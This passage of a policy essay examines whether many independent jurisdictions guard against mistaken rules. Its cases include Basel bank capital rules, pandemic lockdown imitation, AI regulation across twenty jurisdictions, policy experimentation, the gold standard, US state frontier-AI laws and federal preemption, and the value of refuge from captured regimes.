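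House prices fell in 2007. Investors who had made very short-term loans to banks against mortgage-backed securities could not tell which banks held the bad ones, so they stopped lending. Banks then had to sell assets into a falling market. Many used the same kind of risk model, which regulators required or encouraged. As prices fell, these models led them to sell at the same time. Romano thinks the crisis might have stayed largely among American banks with subprime business if the Basel accord had not given banks everywhere a reason to hold similar assets.

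Her main evidence is that banks held more mortgage securities, on average, than insurers, pension funds, mutual funds or hedge funds, and concentrated on them more heavily. She infers that investors without the Basel incentive did not think the securities were worth the risk. The evidence suggests this but does not prove it, because some banks, as she notes, also assembled these securities and held them while looking for buyers, which would have increased their holdings under any rules.

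The accord also led regulators to make the same omissions. Levinson (2010), in *Faulty Basel*, notes that some banks ran out of ready cash rather than capital. Strong rules on cash were almost nonexistent, partly because the revised accord, Basel II, did not require them. All three of Iceland's major banks failed, yet Basel II had let banks hold less capital against loans to Icelandic banks than against loans to highly rated multinational companies, because Iceland's government had a strong credit rating.

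The Basel Committee has no examiners or enforcement powers, and each member country put the accord into its own law. The world still had many legally independent banking regulators, but they had made a single decision about which assets were safe.

### Would the banks have failed together anyway?

Banks also imitate each other without pressure from regulators. Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, give several reasons. A manager who loses money when everyone else does is likely to keep his job. Banks that fail together can expect a rescue, because no government can let most of its banks close. And a bank that becomes more like its rivals makes a joint failure more likely, but it does not consider the harm to the others.

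Romano accepts that there would probably have been some herding without Basel, but she argues that the accord steered banks toward the same assets, those that required the least capital. They therefore had the least protection against the losses they were likely to suffer together.

This is a good reply, but it implies that the accord amplified the crisis and was not its only cause. One detail in Romano's account even favours the herding view. The United States had not finished adopting the revision that tied capital to credit ratings when the crisis began, and American regulators had made a similar rule for mortgage securities on their own. Basel also set only a minimum, so American regulators could have demanded more capital for subprime loans, but politicians of both parties wanted more poor people to own homes. Canada's regulator did set stricter requirements than the accord's minimum,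 and no Canadian bank failed.

Governments adopted common rules to make international banking more stable and to stop countries from giving their own banks an advantage through lax regulation. In 1974 West German regulators had closed Herstatt, a small bank in Cologne, after it had received payments in foreign-exchange deals but before it had made its own, and banks around the world lost money. Levinson credits the cooperation that followed with achievements including higher bank capital than in the 1970s and much faster settlement of transactions.

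Romano answers that supervisors can cooperate across borders without identical rules, as securities regulators already do. She also does not object to every common rule. A simple limit on how much a bank may borrow relative to its capital treats all assets alike, so even a worldwide limit would not push banks towards the same investments. She would let countries substitute such a limit for Basel's weights if their peers approved.

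The distinction applies to AI too. A worldwide duty to report accidents would leave developers free to build and test their models in different ways, but a worldwide safety test that every model must pass would push them all towards the same methods, and they would all miss the problems that the test misses.

### Powerful states and shared experts

A few governments can also make the decision for everyone else. In 1983, after Mexico's default had damaged most big American banks, members of Congress wanted the banks to hold more capital. The banks objected that their Japanese competitors could lend with very little, so Congress asked the Reagan administration to seek common international standards. Talks in Basel stalled because no country wanted to impose higher costs on its own banks. In 1986 the United States and the United Kingdom made their own deal. Levinson writes that Japan joined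 because it feared what a plan designed in London and Washington would do to its banks. The other countries in the talks then signed a weaker version. Supervisors in many emerging economies later adopted Basel II to show that they were as capable as those in rich countries.

Influential states also shaped what counted as capital. Core capital should be able to absorb losses, as shareholders' equity can, but Romano notes that the definition included less reliable items that were prominent in particular countries: deferred tax assets at Japanese banks, rights to service mortgages at American ones, and minority stakes in other financial companies at French and German ones. When the Committee tightened the definition after the crisis, it kept all three and limited each to the same percentage. According to Levinson, some countries had defined capital strictly before Basel and others leniently,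 and Basel II made the lenient approach the international standard. Banks everywhere could therefore use the concessions that powerful states had won for their own banks.

Something similar could happen with AI. If President Macron made the Paris Call's principles a condition of market access, many governments would find it easier to adopt them than to write their own.

Regulators may also make the same mistake because they have learned the same things. Goodhart and Wagner describe how regulators encouraged "best practice" in risk management, which led banks to make nearly identical assessments and so react to shocks in the same way. Following best practice can make each bank safer while making the financial system more fragile. Governments face the same conflict with AI. If one method of testing models is clearly the best, a government would be foolish to choose another, but if all governments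 choose it, they will all miss any hazard that the method cannot detect.

There are also few people who can do such testing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisations including METR and Apollo Research test advanced models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers. METR also has a contract to help the EU's AI Office with methods for assessing the risk that people lose control of a model. This is a sensible use of scarce expertise, but a European assessment that relied on METR's methods would not be fully independent of one METR had done for the developer.

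### How governments copied each other's pandemic measures

In March 2020 governments had to decide within days whether to close schools and restrict people's movements. No treaty required them to act alike, and their hospitals, populations and infection rates differed widely. In *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) found that they still followed each other's lead. The study looked at five measures in the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies: closing schools, closing workplaces, closing public transport, cancelling public events, and restricting movement. About 80% of the countries adopted four of the five within the same two weeks.

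That alone does not prove imitation, because all these countries faced the same virus. Sebhatu and colleagues therefore tested for copying by checking whether a country adopted a measure sooner when more of its neighbours had done so, after allowing for its own infections, healthcare capacity and population. They found that it did. Strong democracies were slower to impose restrictions but more likely to follow nearby countries. The researchers warn that some countries may have locked down too early or too late as a result. However, neighbours also exchange travellers, and official counts missed many early infections, so part of the apparent copying may have been a response to danger that had not yet been recorded.

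Curini, Daniele and Stanig (2025), in *Decision-Making in the Dark*, followed OECD countries from January 2020 to March 2022 and found that governments tended to tighten restrictions in the days after their neighbours did, but that relaxation by neighbours had no discernible effect. This pattern was stronger where institutions were weaker. That is somewhat at odds with the earlier finding about strong democracies, although the two studies cover different periods and measure different qualities of government.

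If the one-way pattern is general, imitation is worse than it first appears. Copying a mistaken rule puts more people under it, and governments seem to copy repeals much less often, even though copying a repeal would end the mistake sooner.

Governments imitated their peers partly for political reasons. IREF, a European think tank, explains in its summary of the research that they wanted to validate their choices and to deflect blame if a policy failed. A bank manager is likewise blamed less for losing money when everyone else loses it too.

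A government with no time to gather evidence may do better by copying a neighbour than by guessing, and a good rule does more good when it spreads. But the government that copies saves effort and is protected from blame, while the loss of an independent judgement affects everybody. Governments left to themselves will therefore probably copy more than is good for the world. Goodhart and Wagner reach the same conclusion about banks, and they propose lower capital requirements for banks whose profits or share prices move less closely with the rest of the sector. Nobody offers governments a comparable reward for being different, so leaving many states sovereign may not be enough to keep their decisions independent.

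### AI rules in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues examined how far AI rules have converged in twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models. These include the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, Brazil, India and Kenya. The study, a draft working paper with data up to 30 July 2026, covers 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. The researchers recorded each document's provisions on assessing serious risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

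They found that the form of governance has converged. Eleven jurisdictions have provisions in all four areas, and most address the same functions in similar terms, drawn from a small set of international reference points. The jurisdictions also rely on the same sorts of institution. About four in five of the 144 bodies named in the documents existed before they had any role in AI, and most are ministries or regulators of particular sectors, such as finance.

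The duties themselves vary much more. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision in force, while the EU and Brazil have more than half of the 85 that exist. Even similar rules may cover different models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and a model must also meet two other conditions. A model between the two thresholds therefore falls into the EU's strictest category but not Korea's.

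Such differences help redundancy, because a model missed by one threshold may be caught by another. But much of the variation is between governments that impose duties and governments that only publish advice, and advice is a weak backup when another country's law fails. There are also fewer independent decisions than jurisdictions. France and Germany get all their binding rules on general-purpose AI from the EU, which the study counts as a separate jurisdiction, and experts told the researchers that Switzerland has written so little because it relies on the reach of the EU's AI Act.

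The twenty jurisdictions also share some omissions, much as banking regulators lacked strong rules on cash. The researchers found no prohibition on offensive cyber capabilities in models, no binding duty to report near misses, and no body responsible for combining reports about different models. Without such a body, a fault that is apparent only across several models could go unnoticed everywhere. Having twenty jurisdictions instead of one adds no protection against these hazards.

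The study's limits could bias its findings in either direction. It leaves out national-security law, which might contain some of the missing prohibitions. It records what documents require, not what people do, although a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there understand ministry guidance as an order. The four areas come partly from the EU's AI Act and international frameworks, so governments that followed those models are easier to find than governments that tried something quite different.

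### Dependence on the same models, chips and cloud providers

Countries with entirely different laws may still buy the same products. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading AI models. As Schwab and colleagues explain, training determines a model's capabilities, and every system built on the model inherits them. Suppose ten health ministries buy diagnostic software from ten local companies that all built on the same American model. If the model misjudges a certain symptom, patients in all ten countries get the same wrong advice. If the ministries also use that model to review the software, they may well miss the error.

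Regulatory mistakes can spread the same way. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether EU rules on AI will spread abroad. On one view, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply the extra paperwork only in Europe. On the other, the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice change the model itself, and a separate version for each market costs too much, so the Code becomes the worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it. If the second view is right, an error in the Code could affect people whose governments never adopted it.

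The suppliers that AI models depend on are just as concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together sell more than half of the world's cloud computing. A war over Taiwan would cut off new chips to almost every country at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on several continents. Authoritarian governments can also buy surveillance systems from the same exporters, so even the capture of several states may have a shared cause.

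Customers notice immediately when a product is withdrawn, as those abroad did when the US government's order led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026. A government can prepare for a withdrawal by keeping a copy of a model whose weights are public, since no foreign government can switch that copy off. A hidden flaw is harder to protect against, because the copy contains it too. To catch such a flaw, the government needs a second model from developers who used different data and methods, and people who can tell which model is wrong when the two disagree.

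## Experimentation and the correction of mistaken rules

Redundancy limits how many people a mistaken rule harms, and experimentation should also limit how long the rule lasts. When governments have different rules, they can see which ones work and replace the ones that don't. This depends on governments learning from each other, and the evidence that they do is mixed.

### Brandeis and the states as laboratories

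In 1925 Oklahoma began to require a licence to make ice for sale, and a state commission could refuse one where existing plants already met the demand. Ernest Liebmann had no licence and challenged the law. In 1932 the US Supreme Court barred Oklahoma from enforcing the law, as Teaching American History's *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* recounts. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, writing that "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory" for new policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

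The Depression had led some businessmen to propose licensing new investment in every industry that had too much capacity. Brandeis thought the objections to the proposal were grave and that nobody knew whether it would work. But science and engineering had advanced by trial and error, and he wanted courts to let governments learn the same way.

The law's results were hard to foresee. He defended it partly because many Oklahomans could not afford a refrigerator, yet by his own figures the average price had fallen from $425 in 1925 to $245 in 1931. Refrigerators later destroyed most of the ice trade. Giberson (2012) objects that Oklahoma's experiment also stopped private businesses from experimenting. A law that licenses AI models also restricts private experiments in this way.

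The argument that many jurisdictions correct mistakes needs five premises:

1. Jurisdictions try different rules.
2. People can observe the results.
3. They can tell whether the rule caused those results.
4. Other governments adopt the rules that work and drop the ones that do not.
5. Everyone can survive a failed trial and recover from it.

### Why governments may experiment too little

Copying a successful policy takes far fewer resources than trying a new one. Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, credit Susan Rose-Ackerman with showing in 1980 how this free-rider problem discourages politicians who want to stay in office from trying new policies.

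A numerical example illustrates their model. Suppose a policy costs a country $30 million to test and has an even chance of working. If it works, it is worth $100 million to each country that adopts it. A country on its own would run the test, because the expected benefit of $50 million exceeds the cost. But suppose an identical neighbour is already running a separate test. The country's own test then helps it only if the neighbour's fails and its own succeeds, which happens a quarter of the time. The expected benefit falls to $25 million, less than the cost, so the country waits. Yet a second test would be worth $25 million to each country, or $50 million to the pair, so together they would be better off running it.

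Let *p* be the chance that an experiment succeeds and *k* its cost as a share of the benefit. A lone country experiments if *p* > *k*. If an identical neighbour is experimenting, the country does so only if *p*(1 − *p*) > *k*, although the second trial benefits the two countries together whenever 2*p*(1 − *p*) > *k*.

Free riding is less of a problem when countries differ, because a neighbour's policy suits them less well. But in Callander and Harstad's model, governments deliberately choose policies that their neighbours will not want to copy, even when another policy would suit their own country better, so that the neighbours have to run trials too. This makes each trial's results less useful to everyone else.

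One proposal is to let jurisdictions experiment first and have a central authority later impose one policy on all of them. Each government would want its own policy to be chosen, so it would have a reason to experiment and to pick a policy the others could accept. This is awkward for defenders of many jurisdictions, because these incentives exist only if some body can impose the winning policy, and once it has done so, no jurisdiction has a different rule to compare against.

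*Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (Strumpf, 2002) compares a central government with separate regional ones in a model where two regions choose between a policy with known results and an untested one. Each separate government ignores what its trial would teach the other. A central government takes this into account, but it must use the same policy in both regions. It experiments more than separate governments if the regions are very similar, and this difference grows with the number of regions. Separate governments may experiment more when there are several untested policies, because each learns more by trying one that its neighbour is not trying. AI regulation seems to fit this last case, since licensing, liability, audits and incident reporting are all candidates and no government has long experience with any of them.

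But a central government can treat regions differently. Hills (2009), in *Federalism and Public Choice*, notes that there is no reason to expect Congress to give Arizona and Maine the same grant for snow ploughs. Strumpf replies that voters in a region chosen for an unpromising trial may block it, and that central policies in industrialised countries are almost always uniform in practice. China is a large exception.

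### China's centrally run trials

A single government can run policy experiments on a large scale. Wang and Yang (2025), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, studied trials that the Chinese government had organised since 1980. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the research, also titled *Policy Experimentation in China*, they collected 19,812 government documents and identified 633 experiments that 98 central ministries and commissions had started.

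A trial predicts the effect of a national policy only if the trial sites resemble the rest of the country and local officials work no harder than they normally would. China's policy trials did not meet either condition. An earlier version of *Policy Experimentation in China* found that more than 80% of the experiments favoured more economically developed places, and it attributed much of this to misaligned incentives. Local politicians also made extra efforts during the trials that could not be reproduced when the policy went national. The central government did not fully allow for these distortions when it interpreted the results. A ministry may therefore credit a policy with success that came from a city's wealth and its leaders' desire for promotion.

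A central government that wants to know what a policy does has an advantage over independent states, because it can choose at random where the policy starts. In 1997 Mexico began paying poor mothers whose children attended school and health clinics, and it chose by lot which of about 500 villages would receive the payments first. Later differences between the villages were therefore probably due to the payments. Comparisons between independent states are rarely as clean, since each state picks its rules for its own reasons.

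A central government that allows local experiments may later stop wanting them. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) used millions of documents from 2004 to 2020 to map how policies spread through China. They found that a turn towards central control after 2013 reduced local adaptation, often at an economic cost. In a world of independent states, no government can call off everyone else's experiments. A central government is also unlikely to let a province test whether it would do better on its own, so experiments that need central permission can correct the details of a regime more easily than the regime itself.

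### How policies spread among American states

A trial in one jurisdiction can correct mistaken rules elsewhere only if other governments act on the result. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, traced 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020. For each policy and year, they tried to predict which states without the policy would adopt it.

DellaVigna and Kim score how concentrated a law is among the states nearest to a given state. If 16 states already have the law and 5 of them are among the 15 nearest to Ohio, that is about what chance would produce, and the score is near 0. If 10 of them are, the score is close to 1. DellaVigna and Kim built comparable scores for states with similar populations and economies, states with similar presidential votes, and states under the same party.

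In the 1970s, states with a neighbours' score of 1 rather than 0 had about 43% higher odds of adopting the law, rising to about 52% by the 2010s. The same comparison for states that voted alike gives about 10% in the 1970s and 62% in the 2010s. Party control predicted little before 2000 but was the strongest predictor by the 2010s, when states fully controlled by one party had about 90% higher odds of adopting the law if other states under the same party had adopted it. Allowing for voters' policy views barely changed the effect of party control, so parties rather than voters seem to be driving it.

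Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, illustrates the change. When it began in 1966, 37 states joined within two years, and their politics did not predict which joined first. When states could later expand it under the Affordable Care Act, Republican states held back, although the federal government paid at least 90% of the cost and more of their residents stood to benefit.

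If states mainly copied what works, party politics should matter less in the spread of policies with proven results. DellaVigna and Kim could check this only for a small group of policies that economists had evaluated. They found that party politics now plays a significant role in the spread of both effective and ineffective ones, but they caution that their results mostly describe patterns rather than establish causes. Some copying, though, is plainly not learning. Strumpf mentions a 1931 California trade law that ten other states copied word for word, including two serious typographical errors.

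The data also leave out repeals, because states rarely repeal laws. This is a bad sign for correcting mistaken rules, and it fits the finding that governments copied their neighbours' pandemic restrictions but not their relaxations. The evidence on countries is somewhat more encouraging. Callander and Harstad cite research that attributes most of the move towards market policies in the late twentieth century to countries learning from similar countries.

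### Leaving the gold standard

The gold standard of the 1920s and 1930s was a mistaken rule that many governments shared and eventually dropped. Each central bank promised to exchange its currency for a fixed weight of gold. If gold flowed out of a country, its central bank had to raise interest rates or shrink the money supply, even in a slump. Countries that gained gold faced no matching pressure to expand their money supply, and France and the United States accumulated more than half of the world's monetary gold. Most economists now think the system deepened the Great Depression and spread it from country to country. Its defenders acted in good faith, since many remembered the inflation after the First World War.

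Like the Basel accord, the gold standard had no enforcer, so countries could leave. Britain left in September 1931 because it was running out of reserves, and the Scandinavian countries soon followed. The United States left in 1933, Belgium in 1935, and France and the Netherlands in 1936.

In 1985 the economists Barry Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs compared the industrial recovery of ten European countries between 1929 and 1935. Countries that had let their currencies fall further against gold generally recovered more. By 1935 British and Swedish output exceeded its 1929 level, while French output was still far below. A cheaper currency helped exports and lowered wages relative to prices, and central banks that no longer had to defend a gold price could reduce interest rates.

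The countries did not leave the gold standard at random, but this probably does not explain the result. Britain left because its position was weak, and France could stay because it had plenty of gold, so one might have expected France to do better. Germany fits the pattern less well, because it recovered quickly without formally devaluing, while controlling foreign exchange and spending heavily on arms.

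The main objection is that the countries that left gold early recovered partly at their neighbours' expense. A cheaper pound, for example, took business from French and Belgian exporters. Comparing leavers with stayers therefore overstates what the world would have gained if everyone had left, because leaving made the stayers worse off. Eichengreen and Sachs accepted that the early leavers hurt other countries, but argued that there would still have been a gain if every country had devalued. The same gold could then have backed more money everywhere, and governments could have used this to speed up the recovery.

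If one authority had controlled every currency, Britain could not have left the gold standard in 1931, and economists would have had no early leavers to study. But that authority could have organised a joint expansion, which the separate governments failed to agree on at a London conference in 1933. And although Britain's recovery was visible to other countries, France stayed on gold for five years after Britain left.

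### Hanson on competition between societies

The economist Robin Hanson's argument depends less on governments learning. In his view, societies adopt many institutions and values without knowing whether they help. A society whose institutions harm it becomes poorer or weaker or has fewer children, and eventually rivals conquer it, outgrow it or attract its people. This competition can remove a bad institution even if nobody understands what was wrong with it.

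Hanson fears that a world government would end this process. Its values would keep changing, as every society's do, but if they changed for the worse, no rival would be there to do better. He compares it to a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when that mood is suicidal, so living long requires hundreds of safe months in a row. A world government with a 1% chance per generation of making a fatal collective choice would have only about a 5% chance of lasting 300 generations. Competence would not necessarily help, because a well-run government can pursue a harmful goal more effectively.

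One objection is that competition favours institutions that win, and these may not be good for the people who live under them. Conquest and slavery, for example, made some societies richer and stronger. Competition through war is also far more dangerous now that several competitors have nuclear weapons.

The process is also slow, and it may already have weakened. Conquest has eliminated very few states since 1945, and North Korea's government has survived for more than 75 years despite terrible results. If bad institutions now disappear mainly because people emigrate or governments imitate better ones, Hanson's argument depends on learning after all. Hanson himself worries that elites around the world increasingly share one culture, in which case many states may not preserve much competition between different ways of life. A world government would lose this competition, but existing states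 may provide less of it than he would like.

### American state laws on frontier AI

The United States is now debating whether its states should experiment with their own rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois has since passed its own law.

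States are testing fewer approaches than the number of laws suggests, because California's and New York's laws are so similar. Their deadlines differ, though, so officials could still learn something by comparing how many incidents developers report and how useful the early reports are. Comparing how the laws affect model safety will be much harder, because developers generally sell the same model in every state. If California's law makes a model safer, New Yorkers get the safer model too.

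Disasters are also too rare for people to tell from states' records which rule is safer. Suppose one state's rule leaves a 1% chance of disaster per year and another's leaves a 2% chance, independently of each other. There is a 74% chance that neither state has a disaster in ten years, in which case their records look identical.

Colorado shows how an experiment can end before it produces any results. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024, then postponed it. Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department sued. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Colorado replaced the law with a version based on notices in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. The original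 law never took effect, so nobody found out whether those requirements worked.

The larger threat to state experiments is pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

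Congress then took up narrower proposals. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and on a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the areas where state frontier laws could most usefully differ.

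Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan began to rewrite the bill. Her outline of 19 November proposes "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does, but not weaker ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. At the end of November she had not released the full text.

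A federal floor would let states experiment only with stricter rules. If the federal rule were too strict, no state could show this by trying a looser one. Someone would also have to decide which laws are more protective, which is not always obvious. One state might require audits but allow 15 days for incident reports, while another requires reports within 72 hours but no audits.

At a debate on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, defended the states as "laboratories of democracy". Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that he also objected to three years of pre-emption, because "Three years is a lifetime in AI". A time limit does at least force Congress to reconsider, unlike a permanent ban. Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, replied that states already impose conflicting duties. Some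 laws require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information that would let them do so. He argued that such conflicts cost small companies the most and could lead some services to leave a state. Neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler of EPIC expected Congress to pass a comprehensive law within a year.

Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let states deal with matters such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety online. The National Governors Association took a similar position in November, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. The association wants the federal government to oversee national and international risks, and states to govern how people use AI in areas that states already oversee.

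### Why experiments fail for irreversible harms

This division makes sense because a state can experiment without risk to the rest of the country, as Brandeis put it, only when the harm from a bad rule stays within the state, as it might with a rule on AI in hiring. A state that lets developers publish model weights can later repeal its rule, but the repeal will not remove the copies already made or protect states that chose a stricter rule.

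Suppose ten jurisdictions each try a different policy. Nine of the policies fail, and each costs its jurisdiction $1 billion a year for five years before being repealed. The tenth succeeds and brings in $1 billion a year, and after five years the other nine jurisdictions copy it and gain the same amount. Over fifty years the failures cost $45 billion and the success brings in $455 billion, so the experiments are well worth running. Now suppose one of the nine failures instead costs all ten jurisdictions $1 billion a year for the whole fifty years. That single failure costs $500 billion, more than the success brings in. A failure that killed everyone would also end all gains from the success.

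Diversity makes this problem worse, because it provides useful evidence by letting governments try things that most others think unwise. Overcautious rules are usually safer to test. People may die because a government delays a useful medicine, but the next government can still approve it.

Some political experiments are also irreversible for the people who live under them. A government that uses AI to watch its opponents may leave citizens unable to vote it out or organise against it. Other countries can learn from the mistake, but this does not help those citizens.

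For harms like these, governments need evidence from sources other than failed policies, such as contained tests, simulations and reports of near misses. Many jurisdictions could still help gather it. For example, ten governments could each test the same unreleased model by a different method and compare the hazards they find, as long as none of them lets the developer release it in the meantime.

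## Refuge from a captured or mistaken regime

People who can no longer vote out their government need a way to leave it. A refuge is a jurisdiction that people, knowledge or institutions can escape to, and where they are safe from the jurisdiction they left.

### Gibbon on Rome and divided Europe

Edward Gibbon gave the classic statement of the idea in 1776. In *Of the Constitution of the Roman Empire*, a chapter of his history of Rome's decline, he gave two reasons why Romans suffered more under their worst emperors than other peoples did under their tyrants. Educated Romans had grown up on the ideas of a free republic, and Romans had nowhere to flee. Once a single man ruled the empire, the world became "a safe and dreary prison for his enemies". In the Europe of Gibbon's time, someone who had angered his king could cross a border and find safety, a new career and the freedom to complain.

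Gibbon argued that other jurisdictions beyond the Roman frontier offered a fugitive no refuge. He would find deserts, hostile tribes whose language he did not know, or kings who depended on Rome and would gladly hand him over to please the emperor. Gibbon also thought that European states sheltered each other's exiles well because they were alike in religion, language and manners. This complicates the case for diverse jurisdictions, because a very different country is less likely to share the faults of the one a refugee is leaving, but is also a harder place to start again.

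He exaggerated a little, since Rome had a powerful neighbour in Persia. Around 531 seven Greek philosophers went to the Persian court after the emperor Justinian stopped pagans from teaching. According to the historian Agathias, they disliked it there and soon went home, but the Persian king made their safety a term of his peace treaty with Justinian.

Besides saving people, a refuge can preserve knowledge and institutions. In *General Observations on the Fall of the Roman Empire in the West*, Gibbon imagined barbarians conquering Europe as far as the Atlantic. Ten thousand ships would then carry what was left of civilised society to America, where European institutions had already taken root. He thought any village could keep up the simplest skills, such as farming and metalwork. Laws and sciences depend on many people working together, so a conqueror can destroy them.

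In a modern case, the Soviet government sided in 1948 with the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and geneticists lost their laboratories and jobs. Research continued in other countries, so when Lysenko fell from favour in the 1960s, Soviet biologists could relearn genetics from foreign colleagues and textbooks. Other jurisdictions therefore helped even scientists who never left. If Lysenko had won over a world academy of sciences, biologists would have had far fewer sources from which to relearn the subject.

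### When the threat of leaving restrains a ruler

A refuge might also help people who stay at home, because a ruler who fears losing his subjects has a reason to treat them better. The economist Albert Hirschman, who fled Berlin in 1933 and helped other refugees escape from Marseille in 1940, examined this possibility. His best-known idea is that people unhappy with an organisation can either leave it ("exit") or stay and complain ("voice"). Heins (2020) recounts that Hirschman realised only much later how strongly exile had influenced this idea.

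In *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978), Hirschman traced the hope that exit would restrain rulers back to the eighteenth century. Montesquieu praised the bill of exchange, a document that let merchants move their wealth abroad unseen. He argued that because kings could no longer simply seize fortunes, they had to govern more wisely. The French statesman Turgot expected emigration to have the same effect. He wrote in 1778 that America's offer of asylum would oblige European governments "to be just and enlightened".

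Hirschman was less hopeful, because rich people also move their money abroad to defeat taxes and social reforms, so capital flight can restrain an elected government as well as a despot. And when discontented people leave, fewer remain to demand change. He cited a study of Italy before the First World War, which found that the socialist vote was lower where emigration was higher. But he suggested that emigration may also have made it safer for European governments to give more people the vote.

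Ireland and East Germany were both losing people in the 1950s, and their governments reacted in opposite ways. In the second half of the decade, about 15 of every 1,000 Irish people emigrated each year, mostly to Britain. Irish political parties began to compete over how to stop this, and in 1958 the country adopted a national economic plan. East Germany, whose people were leaving for West Germany, built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Ireland's government, unlike East Germany's, faced elections, which probably explains much of the difference. If so, the fear of losing people improves a government mainly when its citizens already have some power over it.

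Even with the Wall in place, East Germany let about 25,000 people a year leave legally between 1962 and 1988. It was more willing to approve active opponents, usually after punishing them for applying. The regime used emigration to get rid of critics, but this was risky because people whose neighbours had left became more likely to try to leave themselves. In 1989 mass flight and mass demonstrations together brought the regime down, as Hirschman described in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*. Autocrats in general face this trade-off, according to *Restraining the Huddled Masses* (2018). Emigration leaves them with a more loyal population and brings in money from abroad, but it also exposes their citizens to democracy.

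### Somin on voting with one's feet

The ability to leave is central to law professor Ilya Somin's case against a world state. In *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (2017), he argues that people choose governments better by moving than by voting. A single vote almost never decides an election, so voters have little reason to study the issues. Someone choosing a country to live in decides the outcome, and so has good reason to learn about the options. Nobody could make this choice under a world government. Democracy would be some protection, but Somin points out that even a small yearly risk of falling into dictatorship adds up. At 1% per year, the chance that it happens within a century is about 63%. Somin gives 37%, which is the chance that the democracy survives.

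Somin concedes that a world government might remove today's barriers to migration and let people choose freely among its provinces. This is a serious objection, because less than 4% of humanity lives outside its country of birth, and many others would move if any country they liked would admit them. He replies that many governments restrict movement even within their own borders. He also argues that states could admit more migrants without a world government, which is true, but most have chosen not to.

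Moving to another province can protect people from their provincial government, but it offers little protection from the central government. Before the American Civil War, Massachusetts had abolished slavery, but the federal Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required officials there to help return people who had escaped slavery in other states. Thousands of black Americans moved on to Canada, where the Act had no force.

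Somin values competition between governments as well as escape from them. In a later version for the Cato Institute, he opposes a proposed worldwide minimum tax of 15% on multinational companies because it would weaken that competition. Hirschman's worry about capital flight is a reason to favour such a tax. One can accept Somin's argument about refuge but reject his argument against the tax, since the tax would not stop dissidents from emigrating.

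### What a refuge needs

A refuge requires an independent jurisdiction whose government does not share the aims of the regime the refugee is fleeing. The refugee must be able to leave one country and enter the other, which must be willing to admit him. Its government must then refuse the regime's demands and keep the regime's agents out. The jurisdiction must also survive for as long as the danger lasts.

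The passengers of the liner St. Louis ran into two of these problems. The ship left Hamburg in May 1939 with 937 people on board, nearly all of them Jewish refugees. Cuba let in 28 of them and the United States refused to take the rest. Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands then each took in some of them. Nearly all of those who went to Britain survived the war, but Germany conquered the other three countries in 1940, and 254 of the passengers died in the Holocaust.

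A single refuge is unreliable because all five conditions have to hold. If each has an independent 80% chance, the refuge works only about a third of the time. Ten such refuges would give a 98% chance that at least one works, if they succeeded or failed independently. But they all depend on the refugee's ability to leave home. If there is a 20% chance that he cannot leave, his chance of escape stays below 80% however many countries would take him.

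### Did a divided Europe protect dissent?

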